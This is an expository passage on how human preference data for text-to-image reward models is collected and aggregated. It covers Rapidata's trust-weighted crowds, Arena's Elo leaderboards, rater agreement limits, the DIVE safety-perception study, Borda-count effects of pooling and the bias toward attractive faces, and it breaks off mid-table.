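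Rapidata gives each rater a trust score between 0 and 1. Its documentation page *Interpreting the Results* explains that the score takes the difficulty of the questions into account. To find the winner of a pair, Rapidata adds up the scores of the people who chose each image. Suppose two people with scores of 0.39 and 0.36 choose image A, and one person with a score of 0.85 chooses image B. Image B wins by 0.85 to 0.75, although more people chose A. The labelling company Appen uses a similar rule, which its *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* describes as agreement weighted by trust.

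Trust weights make sense when a question has a right answer. For matters of taste, check questions can only use cases where almost everyone agrees, so the trust score mostly measures whether someone pays attention and understands the task. A careful rater with unusual taste can still score high, but a rater who struggles with a poor translation may score low and then have less influence on questions of taste too.

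Rapidata's customers can also save money by stopping the vote early. Under one option, the system uses the trust scores to estimate the probability that the leading answer is correct, and stops once this passes a threshold. In a sample result from Rapidata's *Early Stopping*, four raters agree and the confidence is 99.4%. The documentation recommends this for tasks with a clear correct answer, and gives "Which image do you prefer?" as an example of a question without one. The warning matters. If 70% of people would choose image A, the first four voters still agree with one another about a quarter of the time, and a customer who stopped there would record a divided pair as nearly certain. (A calculation of this kind might also lie behind HPDv3's unexplained confidence scores.)

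### Turning the votes into scores

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen used the Bradley-Terry model to rank the four generators. In their version, each generator has a positive score p, and the probability that generator i beats generator j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). This is the same as the sigmoid formula used for reward models, with p = eʳ, where r is the reward. On preference, Flux.1 scored highest at 29.86 and Stable Diffusion lowest at 21.99, so the model predicts that Flux.1 would get 58% of the votes in a comparison between the two (29.86 / 51.85).

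The paper calls this lead significant. With about 700,000 votes per question, it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. Like a gap between a reward model's scores, it could reflect divided tastes or a weak shared preference, and random tapping may have narrowed it.

Extra votes also can't correct a mistake in the images. After finishing the paper, the researchers found that an error had corrupted 19 of the prompts given to Stable Diffusion, causing it to produce bland or senseless pictures. They estimate this affected 1.5% of the comparisons and consider the effect negligible. But Stable Diffusion appears in half of the pairs, so if the error spoiled all four of its images for those prompts, the share would be 3.4%.

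Rapidata's later dataset is closer to RichHF-18K. *Beyond Image Preferences* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2025) describes 1.5 million annotations of about 13,000 images by 152,684 people. They rated single images from 1 to 5 for style, coherence and match to the prompt. They also marked prompt words missing from an image, and tapped on up to three faulty places in images with poor scores. For coherence, the team got better results by asking how many errors an image had, then reversing the scale.

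At least 20 people rated each image on each of the three scales, compared with three in RichHF-18K. The dataset gives the average of their ratings, with more weight for more trusted raters. About half of the images were generated from prompts in Rapidata's generator benchmark. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made the rest from about 3,000 DiffusionDB prompts. These prompts came from the Discord community that also supplied ImageRewardDB and HPDv2, though the raters were a new worldwide crowd.

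### Who the app raters are

The 2024 paper's own figures only partly support its description of its benchmark as "truly representative". Relative to their shares of the world's population, Africa and, to a lesser extent, Europe had too many raters, while Asia and North America had too few. The raters were also younger than average. Men and women took part in similar numbers, but a large group gave another answer for gender or didn't answer.

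Rapidata infers each rater's approximate location from how it distributes tasks, but raters report their own age and gender. Its documentation includes a sample result with three raters, two of whom are listed as aged 0–17. One of those two gives healthcare as an occupation. If the sample is real, either children are rating images or some people don't answer these questions truthfully.

Even an exact match by continent would leave large gaps. All the Asian raters could come from a few countries, and people who don't use apps with adverts can't take part. The paper has no information on income or education, and it doesn't report whether people in different regions preferred different images. The company's format could support such an analysis, because it attaches a country and language to each vote, and sometimes an age, gender and occupation.

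### Rapidata's comparison with a paid panel

Prolific runs a panel of paid participants whose identities it has verified. Teikari gave both crowds the same 300 questions, each with a line of text and two images, one of which matched the text. Some questions needed a careful look, such as one where the images showed different numbers of ducks.

| | Prolific | Rapidata |
|---|---|---|
| People | 150 | 5,103 |
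| Answers collected | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Time to collect them | 66 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| Accuracy of single answers | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| Cost of 1,000 answers | $76 | $4 |
| Cost of 1,000 majority labels that are at least 99.5% accurate | $228 | $28 |

Rapidata's raters made about four times as many mistakes as Prolific's, but their answers cost so much less that a customer could buy several for each question and take the majority. With 23 answers per question, Rapidata's majority was right on all 300 questions. Prolific's raters needed seven answers per question to reach the same result.

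Rapidata has an interest in this result, but it is plausible and the company has published the data. However, it applies to questions with right answers, where careless mistakes don't favor any particular answer and a majority vote removes them. A preference vote has no right answer, and carelessness also changes how strong the preference appears. Suppose all the mistakes came from people who guessed. Guessers are right half the time, so about 17% of Rapidata's answers would be guesses, compared with 4% of Prolific's. If careful raters would split 70 to 30 on a pair, the Rapidata crowd would split about 67 to 33. A reward model trained on the vote shares would learn a slightly weaker preference than people have.

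### Voting sites and the Elo update

On Arena, formerly LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, compares images from two unnamed generators and votes for one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, and visitors can vote as often as they like. Some image prompts have been ready-made rather than written by the voter, and until February 2026 the leaderboard had separate categories for the two kinds.

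When Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched its image arena, it supplied the prompts and asked voters which image reflected the prompt better, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. To encourage people to keep voting, it shows them a personal ranking of the generators after 30 votes, according to its *Text to Image Model Leaderboard*. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site for a Chinese audience.

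To turn a stream of votes into a ranking, a site can use the Elo system, which comes from chess. Before each vote, it calculates the probability that generator A will win from the two current ratings:

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

After the vote, it updates A's rating:

new R(A) = R(A) + k · (S − E(A))

S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and k sets the largest possible change. Suppose A has a rating of 1,300, B has 1,200, and k is 32. Then E(A) is 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36, or 11.5 points, and B loses the same number, so the ratings become 1,311.5 and 1,188.5. If B wins, A loses 20.5 points to B, and the ratings become 1,279.5 and 1,220.5. An upset moves more points because the result is further from what the ratings predicted.

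Elo ratings depend somewhat on the order of the votes, since each update starts from the latest ratings. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together, so their order makes no difference. Its scores use a similar scale, and people often call them Elo scores.

As with reward-model scores, only the gaps between scores on the same list are meaningful. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had 1,339 points in one 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* and 1,171 in the autumn version, but that drop is not evidence that people came to like its images less.

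### Arena's size and rules in 2026

On December 16, 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) listed 3,846,390 votes on 37 generators. By June 3, 2026, it listed 5,367,560 votes on 66 generators (Arena, 2026). By November 29, it listed 88 generators, and the art category had 953,510 votes (Arena, 2026). The votes are spread unevenly across generators. In June, one Google model had appeared in 782,746 votes, with a margin of error of 3 points, while one Recraft model had appeared in only 2,509, with a margin of 11 points.

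The site has also changed which votes count. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site began removing people with statistically abnormal voting patterns in September 2025 and duplicate image votes in January 2026. In February, after an analysis of more than 4 million image prompts, it added a filter for unsuitable ones, such as requests for a text-only résumé, a video, or a joke about currency trading. A language model does the filtering, so AI now helps determine which human votes count toward the ranking. The filter removed about 15% of the prompts. The stronger generators' scores then rose and the weaker ones' fell, as one would expect if votes on meaningless prompts were close to random.

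Arena, a public voting site, found that voters favoured the answer on the left in blind battles it had inserted into ordinary chats since March 2026. It corrected its rankings for text, vision, search and documents, but its changelog lists no such correction for images. If a site assigns generators to the left or right at random, this bias cancels out in the ranking, but each vote it changes still puts a wrong label on a pair in the training data.

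Developers have good reason to care about these rankings. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) puts the model's rank in the headline and reports a 79-point gain over the previous version. By the Elo formula, the new version should win about 61% of votes against the old one.

Arena lets companies test several versions of an unreleased model under codenames before choosing one to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which examined Arena's text rankings, criticised this practice because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Arena replied that the effect is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive. Even if Arena is right, the practice affects what people get from image generators, because a company that releases the version voters liked best is letting their preferences shape its product, even if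 it never trains on their votes.

### Which votes others can train on

The individual pairs and votes that a reward model learns from are harder to get than leaderboard scores, which rate a generator as a whole. Arena shares some of its data publicly and some privately with developers, and it earns money by selling them evaluations. The 140,000 conversations in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* came only from the text arena. A later Arena release covers the image leaderboard, but it contains the score history without the votes or images behind it. Outsiders therefore can't use either release to check what Ban and colleagues' reward model learned from its roughly 5 million Arena votes.

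Imgsys, another image voting site, published its prompts but not its images, so the volunteers behind Hugging Face's *Open Preference Dataset for Text-to-Image Generation by the 🤗 Community* had to generate new images from such prompts with Flux and Stable Diffusion. Rapidata has released its rich-feedback dataset in full, partly to advertise its service.

### Crowds compared with screened annotators

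A crowd limits the influence of any one person. Rapidata's raters cast only about 15 votes each, so one rater's taste has almost no effect on the data, whereas one HPDv2 labeller's dislike of a style could affect thousands of pairs. Arena limits individual influence less, because enthusiasts can vote as often as they like and also choose the subjects.

Adding more raters doesn't remove a preference that most of them share. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues explain why in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (2023), using a simple model in which each rater gives every feature of an item some weight and adds up the results. If the weights on an irrelevant feature vary around zero, they average out across the crowd, but if most raters give it a positive weight, the bias remains however many people vote. In image ratings, the feature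 might be an attractive face or strong colour. Counting trusted raters' votes more heavily wouldn't help, since an attentive person can have the same bias.

The researchers also simulated two ways of asking a crowd. In one, raters labelled single items and the majority decided. In the other, they compared two items at a time and Elo scores combined the answers. Comparisons were more accurate under most conditions and held up better against spam, while majority voting amplified shared biases. One reason is that people set their thresholds differently, so one rater's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4, but this doesn't matter when both choose the better of two images. That favours the pairs in Rapidata's 2024 study and on Arena over the five-point ratings in Rapidata's later dataset. However, the simulations concerned judgements such as whether a comment is toxic, and they assumed that the population's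 average opinion is a meaningful target. They also left out unrepresentative raters, a serious problem for sites whose voters choose to take part.

Screened annotators can learn a long set of rules like ImageRewardDB's, an advantage that extra crowd votes can't replace. A phone user with four seconds per pair can answer only a one-sentence question. Crowds are therefore better suited to recording first impressions than to applying a company's standards, and a developer who wants both kinds of rating has to collect them separately.

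## How far raters agree, and what averaging does to disagreement

When two of ImageRewardDB's annotators judged the same pair of images, they preferred the same one 65.3% of the time. HPDv2's labellers agreed 78.1% of the time, and choosing at random would give 50%. The two teams measured agreement on very different images, so the higher figure may not mean that HPDv2's labellers are more consistent.

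Xu and colleagues used 778 pairs of Stable Diffusion images from 40 prompts. Wu and colleagues used HPDv2's test set, for which ten people ranked images from nine generators and some real photographs. Several generators were far weaker than the others, and agreement depended heavily on which two were compared.

| Images compared in HPDv2 | Agreement between two labellers |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% |
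| DALL·E 2 and VQ-Diffusion | 80.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and real photographs | 65.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 65.2% |
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6% |

Nearly everyone agreed when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with those from GLIDE, an early OpenAI model. Between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, agreement was 65.2%, about the same as in ImageRewardDB. The gap between 65% and 78% therefore probably comes mostly from the images, and is weak evidence of which group was more careful. A team that labels images from several strong generators of similar quality can expect an agreement rate near the bottom of the table.

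Measured agreement also depends on how ties are counted. For *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (2025), raters compared two written answers about whether an image was real. They agreed 68.0% of the time when "tie" and "both bad" counted as answers, and 98.3% of the time when both raters picked a winner. Ties also affect the final label. *TIT-Score* (2025) describes a panel of 15 annotators in which an image wins if at least eight annotators express a preference and at least 75% of those choose it. An image could therefore win with six votes against two and seven ties, even though only 40% of the panel chose it.

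In ImageRewardDB, a single annotator agreed with another single annotator 65.3% of the time, but with the majority of annotators only 53.9% of the time. This is hard to explain if both figures used the same method, because a majority should be at least as easy to agree with as one of its members. The team may have treated ties differently in the two calculations.

To compare preference with other kinds of judgement, it helps to correct for chance:

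κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. With two equally likely answers, 65.3% agreement gives a κ of 0.31 and 78.1% gives 0.56. Raters agree more on factual questions about images. For *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 annotators answered yes-or-no questions about what 600 images contained, with three people per image. Their κ was 0.72, and all three gave the same answer 84.9% of the time. The κ fell to 0.60 on negated statements, such as those saying an object is absent.

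### The limit on pairwise accuracy

Disagreement limits how well any reward model can do when tested on individual raters' labels. Suppose a share m of people prefer the more popular image in a pair. Two people chosen at random agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². A reward model without information about who gave the label does best by always picking the more popular image, and it is then right with probability m.

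The highest accuracy a scorer can reach depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. If every pair divides people in the same proportion, 65.3% agreement implies a split of about 78 to 22, so the limit is about 78%. At the other extreme, people could be unanimous on 31% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Agreement would still be 65.3%, but the limit would also be 65.3%. Other mixtures give limits between these two. For HPDv2, the same calculation gives a range from 78% to 87.5%.

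ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1% is therefore better than it looks. It is 15 points above guessing, and the most that any scorer could manage on pairs like those in the agreement study is between 15 and 28 points above guessing. (The accuracy test used pairs from a more like-minded set of annotators, so its limit may be somewhat higher.)

HPS v2, the reward model trained on HPDv2, scored 83.3%, above the 78.1% agreement between two people. Wu and colleagues explain that a model trained on many people's labels can learn their average preference, while one person's choice is a noisier guide to that average. They also report that a single person matches the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time, which is a more suitable benchmark. *NegT2IBench* likewise describes agreement between annotators as a reference for its own scores, not an upper bound. *Pref-GRPO* treats such agreement as a practical ceiling,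 but a scorer can exceed it without detecting anything that people miss.

Accuracy figures from different datasets aren't comparable. A test set without disputed pairs, such as one filtered with HPDv3's method, has a higher maximum accuracy, so the same reward model will usually score better on it.

### People and AI models on separate qualities

A single preference label also hides which qualities people agree about. *EditReward* (2025), which covers edited images, found that experts agreed to different extents on whether an edit followed the instruction and on its visual quality.

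In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) looked at more qualities and compared people with multimodal language models. They generated pairs of images with 14 open models. More than 40 AI researchers compared the images in each pair on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, objects, style and overall quality, using a five-step scale from one image being much better to the other being much better. The language models answered the same questions about the same pairs.

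| Quality | κ, GPT-4o and people | Correlation, GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|---|
| Objects match the prompt | 0.229 | 0.501 |
| Anatomy | 0.152 | 0.398 |
| Composition | 0.147 | 0.467 |
| Aesthetics | 0.127 | 0.376 |
| Artifacts | 0.117 | 0.349 |
| Style | 0.110 | 0.337 |
| Overall | 0.176 | 0.461 |

GPT-4o had the highest κ of the five general-purpose models on every quality. On overall quality, its κ was slightly higher than PickScore's (0.176 against 0.164), but its correlation was lower (0.461 against 0.498). The paper concludes that the models align well with people overall. A κ of 0.18 is weak support for that, even though this version of κ gives no credit for near misses on the five-step scale. When the researchers compared part of their data with ratings from college students, κ ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 across the qualities.

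Only one person judged each pair in the main study, so the researchers could not measure agreement on individual pairs there. They instead calculated Krippendorff's alpha over the ratings each generator received. This measures whether people tended to like the same generators, which is easier to reach than agreement on individual pairs. The generators' Elo ratings correlated at 0.87 with those from ImgSys, the public voting site.

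People's overall verdicts correlated with every quality except the presence of the right objects, and most closely with aesthetics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall verdicts did correlate with the presence of the right objects, and GPT-4o's answers on the separate qualities hardly correlated with each other. Parthasarathy and colleagues take this to mean that the models have not learned how people reason about images. The difference could also arise partly because someone who likes an image may rate it higher on every quality. Since the same person gave all seven ratings for a pair, this habit would strengthen the correlations without any deeper reasoning.

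The researchers then built simpler tests with known answers. For anatomy, they rendered a 3D human body with either normal or impossible joint positions. A human evaluator was right 78.2% of the time, while GPT-4o scored 51.6% and Claude 52.0%, close to guessing. The models often misclassified energetic poses, such as a person kicking a football, as impossible. In a second test, of whether one object was above, below or beside another, the human scored 99% and GPT-4o 75.2%. A small model the researchers trained for each task scored 91.2% on position but only 57.6% on anatomy.

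All the general-purpose models date from 2024, so these scores aren't a guide to what current AI judges can detect. The study still shows that two judges can have similar overall agreement with people and yet miss different faults. If a developer labels a million pairs with a judge that can't recognise a broken elbow, the labels will contain almost no information about that fault.

### DIVE and perceived harm

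The largest study of who disagrees with whom about generated images concerns safety. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people from 30 groups defined by two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. Their dataset, DIVE, has 31,980 responses to 1,000 images and their prompts, or about 32 per image. Raters gave each image two scores from 0 to 4, for how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it. Harmfulness is different from preference, since someone can find an image of a car crash disturbing and still prefer it to other images of a car crash.

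The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people looked for innocent-seeming prompts that lead to harmful images. Five "policy raters", trained in safety guidelines, had already judged each image. The DIVE team chose images on which the policy raters and the submitter had disagreed. In the final set, 450 images involved bias, 300 were sexually explicit and 250 were violent.

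Reliability was 0.24 on a chance-corrected scale like κ. That is very low, but the images were selected because they were disputed, and reliability would probably be higher for an ordinary sample.

Women gave an average score of 1.08 for harm to themselves, compared with 0.85 for men. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77, the widest gap between ethnic groups. These differences are statistically reliable but small compared with the differences between individuals. A randomly chosen woman has a 55% chance of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen man, counting ties as half. For a Black and a White rater the figure is 57%, and between the youngest and oldest age bands it is 50.3%. All the gaps shrink when raters estimate the harm to others.

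Knowing someone's group doesn't make their answers much more predictable. Reliability was 0.25 among women and 0.24 among men, so each group disagreed internally about as much as the whole pool did. Some groups defined by both age and ethnicity agreed more among themselves than with other raters. Black raters aged 18 to 27 had a reliability of 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else, a ratio of 1.38, and for Black raters aged 28 to 43 the ratio was 1.29. These were the only combined groups whose ratios remained significant after correcting for the number of groups tested. A dataset balanced by gender, age and ethnicity would capture a few such patterns, but most of the disagreement would remain within the groups.

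Rastogi and colleagues also simulated ordinary safety reviews, in which a few people score each image and their average score determines whether it is flagged. They repeatedly drew a panel of five responses from one group and a second panel of five from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each tended to flag between 24 and 28 bias images that the other panel passed, while White panels tended to pass 17 that the other panel flagged. For any group, this is at most about 6% of the 450 bias images, but it shows that the choice of panel can reverse a verdict.

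The diverse raters also disagreed most with the policy raters about bias. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) found, in an earlier report on the same study, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, that 25% of images were rated safe by most policy raters but unsafe by the diverse raters. Some violent images got the opposite ratings. Two automated safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, also missed many of the bias cases. The classifiers and the policy raters all rated 509 of the 1,000 images safe, and 307 of those involved bias.

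DIVE's selection of images exaggerates this gap by making the policy raters look more lenient than they were overall. In the original challenge data, a majority of policy raters called about 53% of the images unsafe. In DIVE the share is 24%, because the team prioritized images that split opinion and, among evenly split cases, those where the policy raters had overruled the submitter. The researchers have no demographic information on the policy raters, so they can't tell whether the gap comes from the safety guidelines or from who the raters were.

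The team tried to imitate the groups with Gemma, a small AI model with 4 billion parameters. When the prompt specified which group to represent, the model's scores correlated with that group's at 0.23 on average, compared with 0.024 when it didn't. But the prompt with the demographic details also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, which the other prompt did not. Leaving out the direction of the scale could by itself lower the correlation with every group, so the improvement may have little to do with demographics.

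### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The usual remedy for disagreement is to ask more people. Suppose that a pair has a right answer, and that five raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The majority is right 84% of the time, and with 25 such raters this rises to 98%.

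The calculation fails when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that on 20% of pairs, strong colours lead every rater to choose the wrong image, and on the other 80% each rater is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of five is right on only 79% of pairs, and adding more raters cannot raise this above 80%.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared error uses up the benefit of a larger crowd. If the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, the average of n raters is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

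n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred raters are worth 4.8 independent ones, and a million are worth less than five.

Asking an AI judge the same question several times averages out random variation in its answers, but not a consistent bias, such as one toward glossy skin. In this respect, using one AI judge for a whole dataset is like hiring one person to label all of it. The members of a human crowd have different biases, so some of them cancel out, though people from one country or one hobby may share many tastes.

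### What pooling does to a divided population

Unlike the questions discussed so far, questions of taste may have no right answer, and pooling votes then has a different effect.

Suppose 60% of people prefer image A with probability 0.9, because they like painterly pictures, and the other 40% prefer it with probability 0.1. The pooled rate is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

and the Bradley-Terry score gap that fits it best is log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. Trained on the first group alone, the reward model would learn a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 in favour of A. Trained on the second group alone, it would learn 2.2 in favour of B. The pooled model records a weak preference where there is strong disagreement. Nobody in this population has the preference it has learned.

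GRPO divides by the group's spread, so a small reward gap no longer makes the generator's update more cautious. If half the images in a group are like A and half like B, the A-like images get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whether the gap is 0.32 or 2.2. The generator then moves towards painterly pictures as strongly as if everyone had preferred them.

Majority voting makes the problem worse, especially with larger panels, which reduce random error but also remove the minority's preference from the labels. If five people drawn from this population vote on each such pair, A wins 65% of the time. With 101 people, A wins about 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.9. The reward model would then score A as a clearer winner than even A's supporters consider it.

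### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain in general terms what a reward model learns from mixed labels. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions. Combining HPDv2, whose instructions put aesthetic appeal first, with ImageRewardDB, whose instructions usually put fidelity first, creates hidden context unless the model's input identifies which instructions applied to each pair.

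Their main theorem is that the reward model ranks options by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. In this setting, the Borda count of an image is its average probability of beating the other images. The reason is fairly simple. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the scores have to reproduce how often each image wins in total. An image with a higher score also has a higher predicted chance against any given rival, so the order of the scores has to follow the order of the average win rates. (The full proof also handles a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that the loss has a minimum.)

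Averaging preferences can rank an image first even when most people prefer another. Take three images for the prompt "a portrait of a fisherman": a painting, a photograph and a blurred copy of the photograph. Suppose 60% of people prefer the painting, then the photograph, then the blurred copy. The other 40% dislike the painting so much that they rank it last, below even the blurred copy.

| Image | Beats the painting | Beats the photograph | Beats the blurred copy | Average |
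|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Photograph | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blurred copy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The photograph gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer the painting to it. The photograph is arguably a sensible compromise, since nobody puts it last, but the painting would win if the blurred copy weren't in the dataset. The learned preference therefore depends partly on which other images the generators happened to make, even when nobody's taste changes.

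A Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If the painting's supporters pretended to prefer the blurred copy to the photograph, the photograph's average would fall to 40% and the painting would win. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but visitors to a public voting site might do it if they cared which style won.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give every option any score, and an equal chance of comparison for every pair. Real datasets depart from these assumptions. Pick-a-Pic, for instance, keeps the winning image on screen, so popular images appear in more pairs. The ranking can therefore differ from the Borda count, but the problem of averaging over unseen differences remains.

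Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college-advice chatbot are well off and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a few users need the grant badly. Mentioning it gives the higher average benefit, but the pooled comparisons favour leaving it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also prove that the reward model does rank options by average benefit if the unrecorded influences on people's choices act like random noise that affects every option in the same way. Carelessness can fit this description, but a group's settled dislike of a style doesn't.

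Their proposed remedy is to have the reward model learn a range of scores for each option. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a spread s, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single 58% vote for A can't show whether the means are close or the spread is large, but many comparisons can. A divisive image sometimes loses to images that nearly everyone considers poor, while a merely average image seldom does.

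The researchers tested this on text, using chatbot answers that some raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but fell to 0.53 when the two were combined, even though the model was never given the quality each rater had judged. A developer could use the same check to see whether image datasets can safely be merged.

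### Giving minority labels less weight

*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem in image generators, with a different approach. It defines a minority label as one that goes against what most people would choose, through either a mistake or unusual taste. One example from Pick-a-Pic is a pair of images for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". The app user chose the image on the right, but 18 of the 25 people the researchers asked preferred the one on the left.

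To see how much such labels matter, they reversed a random share of Pick-a-Pic's labels and used Diffusion-DPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the altered data. Before this training, the model's average ImageReward score was −0.15.

| Labels reversed | Diffusion-DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Reversing 20% of the labels cut Diffusion-DPO's improvement by about half. Adaptive-DPO, the researchers' own method, did better with the partly reversed labels than Diffusion-DPO did with the original ones.

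Adaptive-DPO estimates which labels are minority labels during training. It keeps the current generator and running averages of its earlier versions, and calculates for each of them how strongly it favours the labelled winner, relative to the frozen original. Call this number ℓ. The method then combines two quantities: c, which is high when the versions disagree with the label, and v, the variance of ℓ between versions. Their product u determines the weight of the pair in the loss:

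weight = 1 / (1 + k · u)

With k at 10, the setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pair with u = 0.1 counts half as much as a pair with u = 0. A second term pushes the generator to be more confident about pairs with low u. Zhang and colleagues call c "intra-annotator confidence" and v "inter-annotator stability", but both are measured from the generator's own outputs and use no information about annotators. Because the method multiplies c and v, a label that every version of the generator strongly contradicts can keep most of its weight if they all contradict it to the same degree.

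The method relies on the fact that networks tend to learn the common pattern in their data first and the exceptions later. Mistaken labels and sincere but unusual preferences are both exceptions, so the method can't distinguish between them and reduces the influence of both. This may be reasonable for a company that wants one generator to please most people, but it doesn't help people with less common tastes.

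The experiments with reversed labels are good evidence about random mistakes but weaker evidence about taste, which depends on the content of the images, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The results also depend on the training method. *Pref-GRPO* reports that its training held up when 10% of comparisons were randomly flipped. This makes sense because the method uses each image's win rate across its group, where independent flips partly cancel. The flips also pull every expected win rate towards 50% by the same factor, and dividing by the group's spread removes that effect. A systematic preference for one style would not cancel this way.

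On the original labels, Adaptive-DPO raised the ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.87 to 0.95 for the larger SDXL. Part of the first gain may come from a weak baseline, because training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the winning images, with no attempt to identify minority labels, reached 0.31. Zhang and colleagues also tried relabelling every pair by a majority vote of the original app user and four scoring models, which reached 0.32. Any three scoring models that agree can outvote the user.

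The same four scoring models (ImageReward, PickScore, HPS and an aesthetic predictor) also supplied the test results. Each gives an image a single score, whoever is viewing it, so a generator can stop producing images that suit minority tastes without its score falling. To measure that change, the researchers would have had to show the new images to people with those tastes.

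## Experiments on how people judge images

Agreement rates show how often people choose the same image, but not why. To find out why, researchers have to change one thing, such as the faces in the pictures or the wording of the question, and hold the rest constant. One such experiment traced the effect of attractive faces from people's rankings to reward models and then to generated images.

### Attractive faces in a quality ranking

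Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, recruited 51 people through Prolific and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but each set contained two generated faces and two photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

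The main analysis compares only the two photographs in each set. Photographs have no generation errors, so someone ranking by fidelity should have little reason to put one above the other. For each participant, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one and averaged the differences over all the sets. These averages tended to be positive for both fidelity (p = 0.0018) and aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006), whereas they would scatter around zero if attractiveness played no part.

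The effect was larger when the instruction mentioned aesthetic preference, but the evidence for this difference is weaker. The p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, which is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual cut-off. With 47 people divided between two instructions, the study is also too small to estimate well how much the wording matters.

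Whether a preference for attractive faces counts as an error depends on what annotators were asked. Choosing the more attractive face is a valid answer to a question about aesthetic preference, but a mistake when the question is about fidelity. Pick-a-Pic asked its users only which image they preferred, so its labels may record their taste accurately and still be a poor guide to image quality.

The photographs show celebrities, but participants did not give significantly higher ranks to the faces they rated as more familiar. Celebrity portraits are still an unusual sample, and the effect could be larger or smaller with ordinary faces.

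The order of the tasks is a bigger concern. Participants rated attractiveness after the ranking, so they may have rated a face highly partly because they had just put it first. *Too beautiful to be fake* (Makowski, Te and colleagues, 2025) used the opposite order. Its 150 participants first rated 109 faces, all of them real, and were then told that some were AI-generated and asked to pick those out. According to PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI generated*, men more often judged attractive faces to be real, while women did so for both very attractive and very unattractive faces. Attractiveness can therefore affect judgements of realness even when the ratings come first, though the relationship is not always linear.

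Mannering and colleagues also noticed that people who spent longer on the survey showed less bias. The trend was not statistically significant, but it is worth testing in a larger study because many crowd raters spend only a few seconds on each pair.

### A simulated leaderboard

The researchers then used the participants' choices to simulate a voting site. They put photographs on one team and generated faces on the other, started both at 1,500 Elo points, and ran through the votes in 10,000 random orders. One matchup set the less attractive photographs against the more attractive generated images, and the other did the reverse.

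| | Less attractive photographs, more attractive AI faces | More attractive photographs, less attractive AI faces |
|---|---|---|
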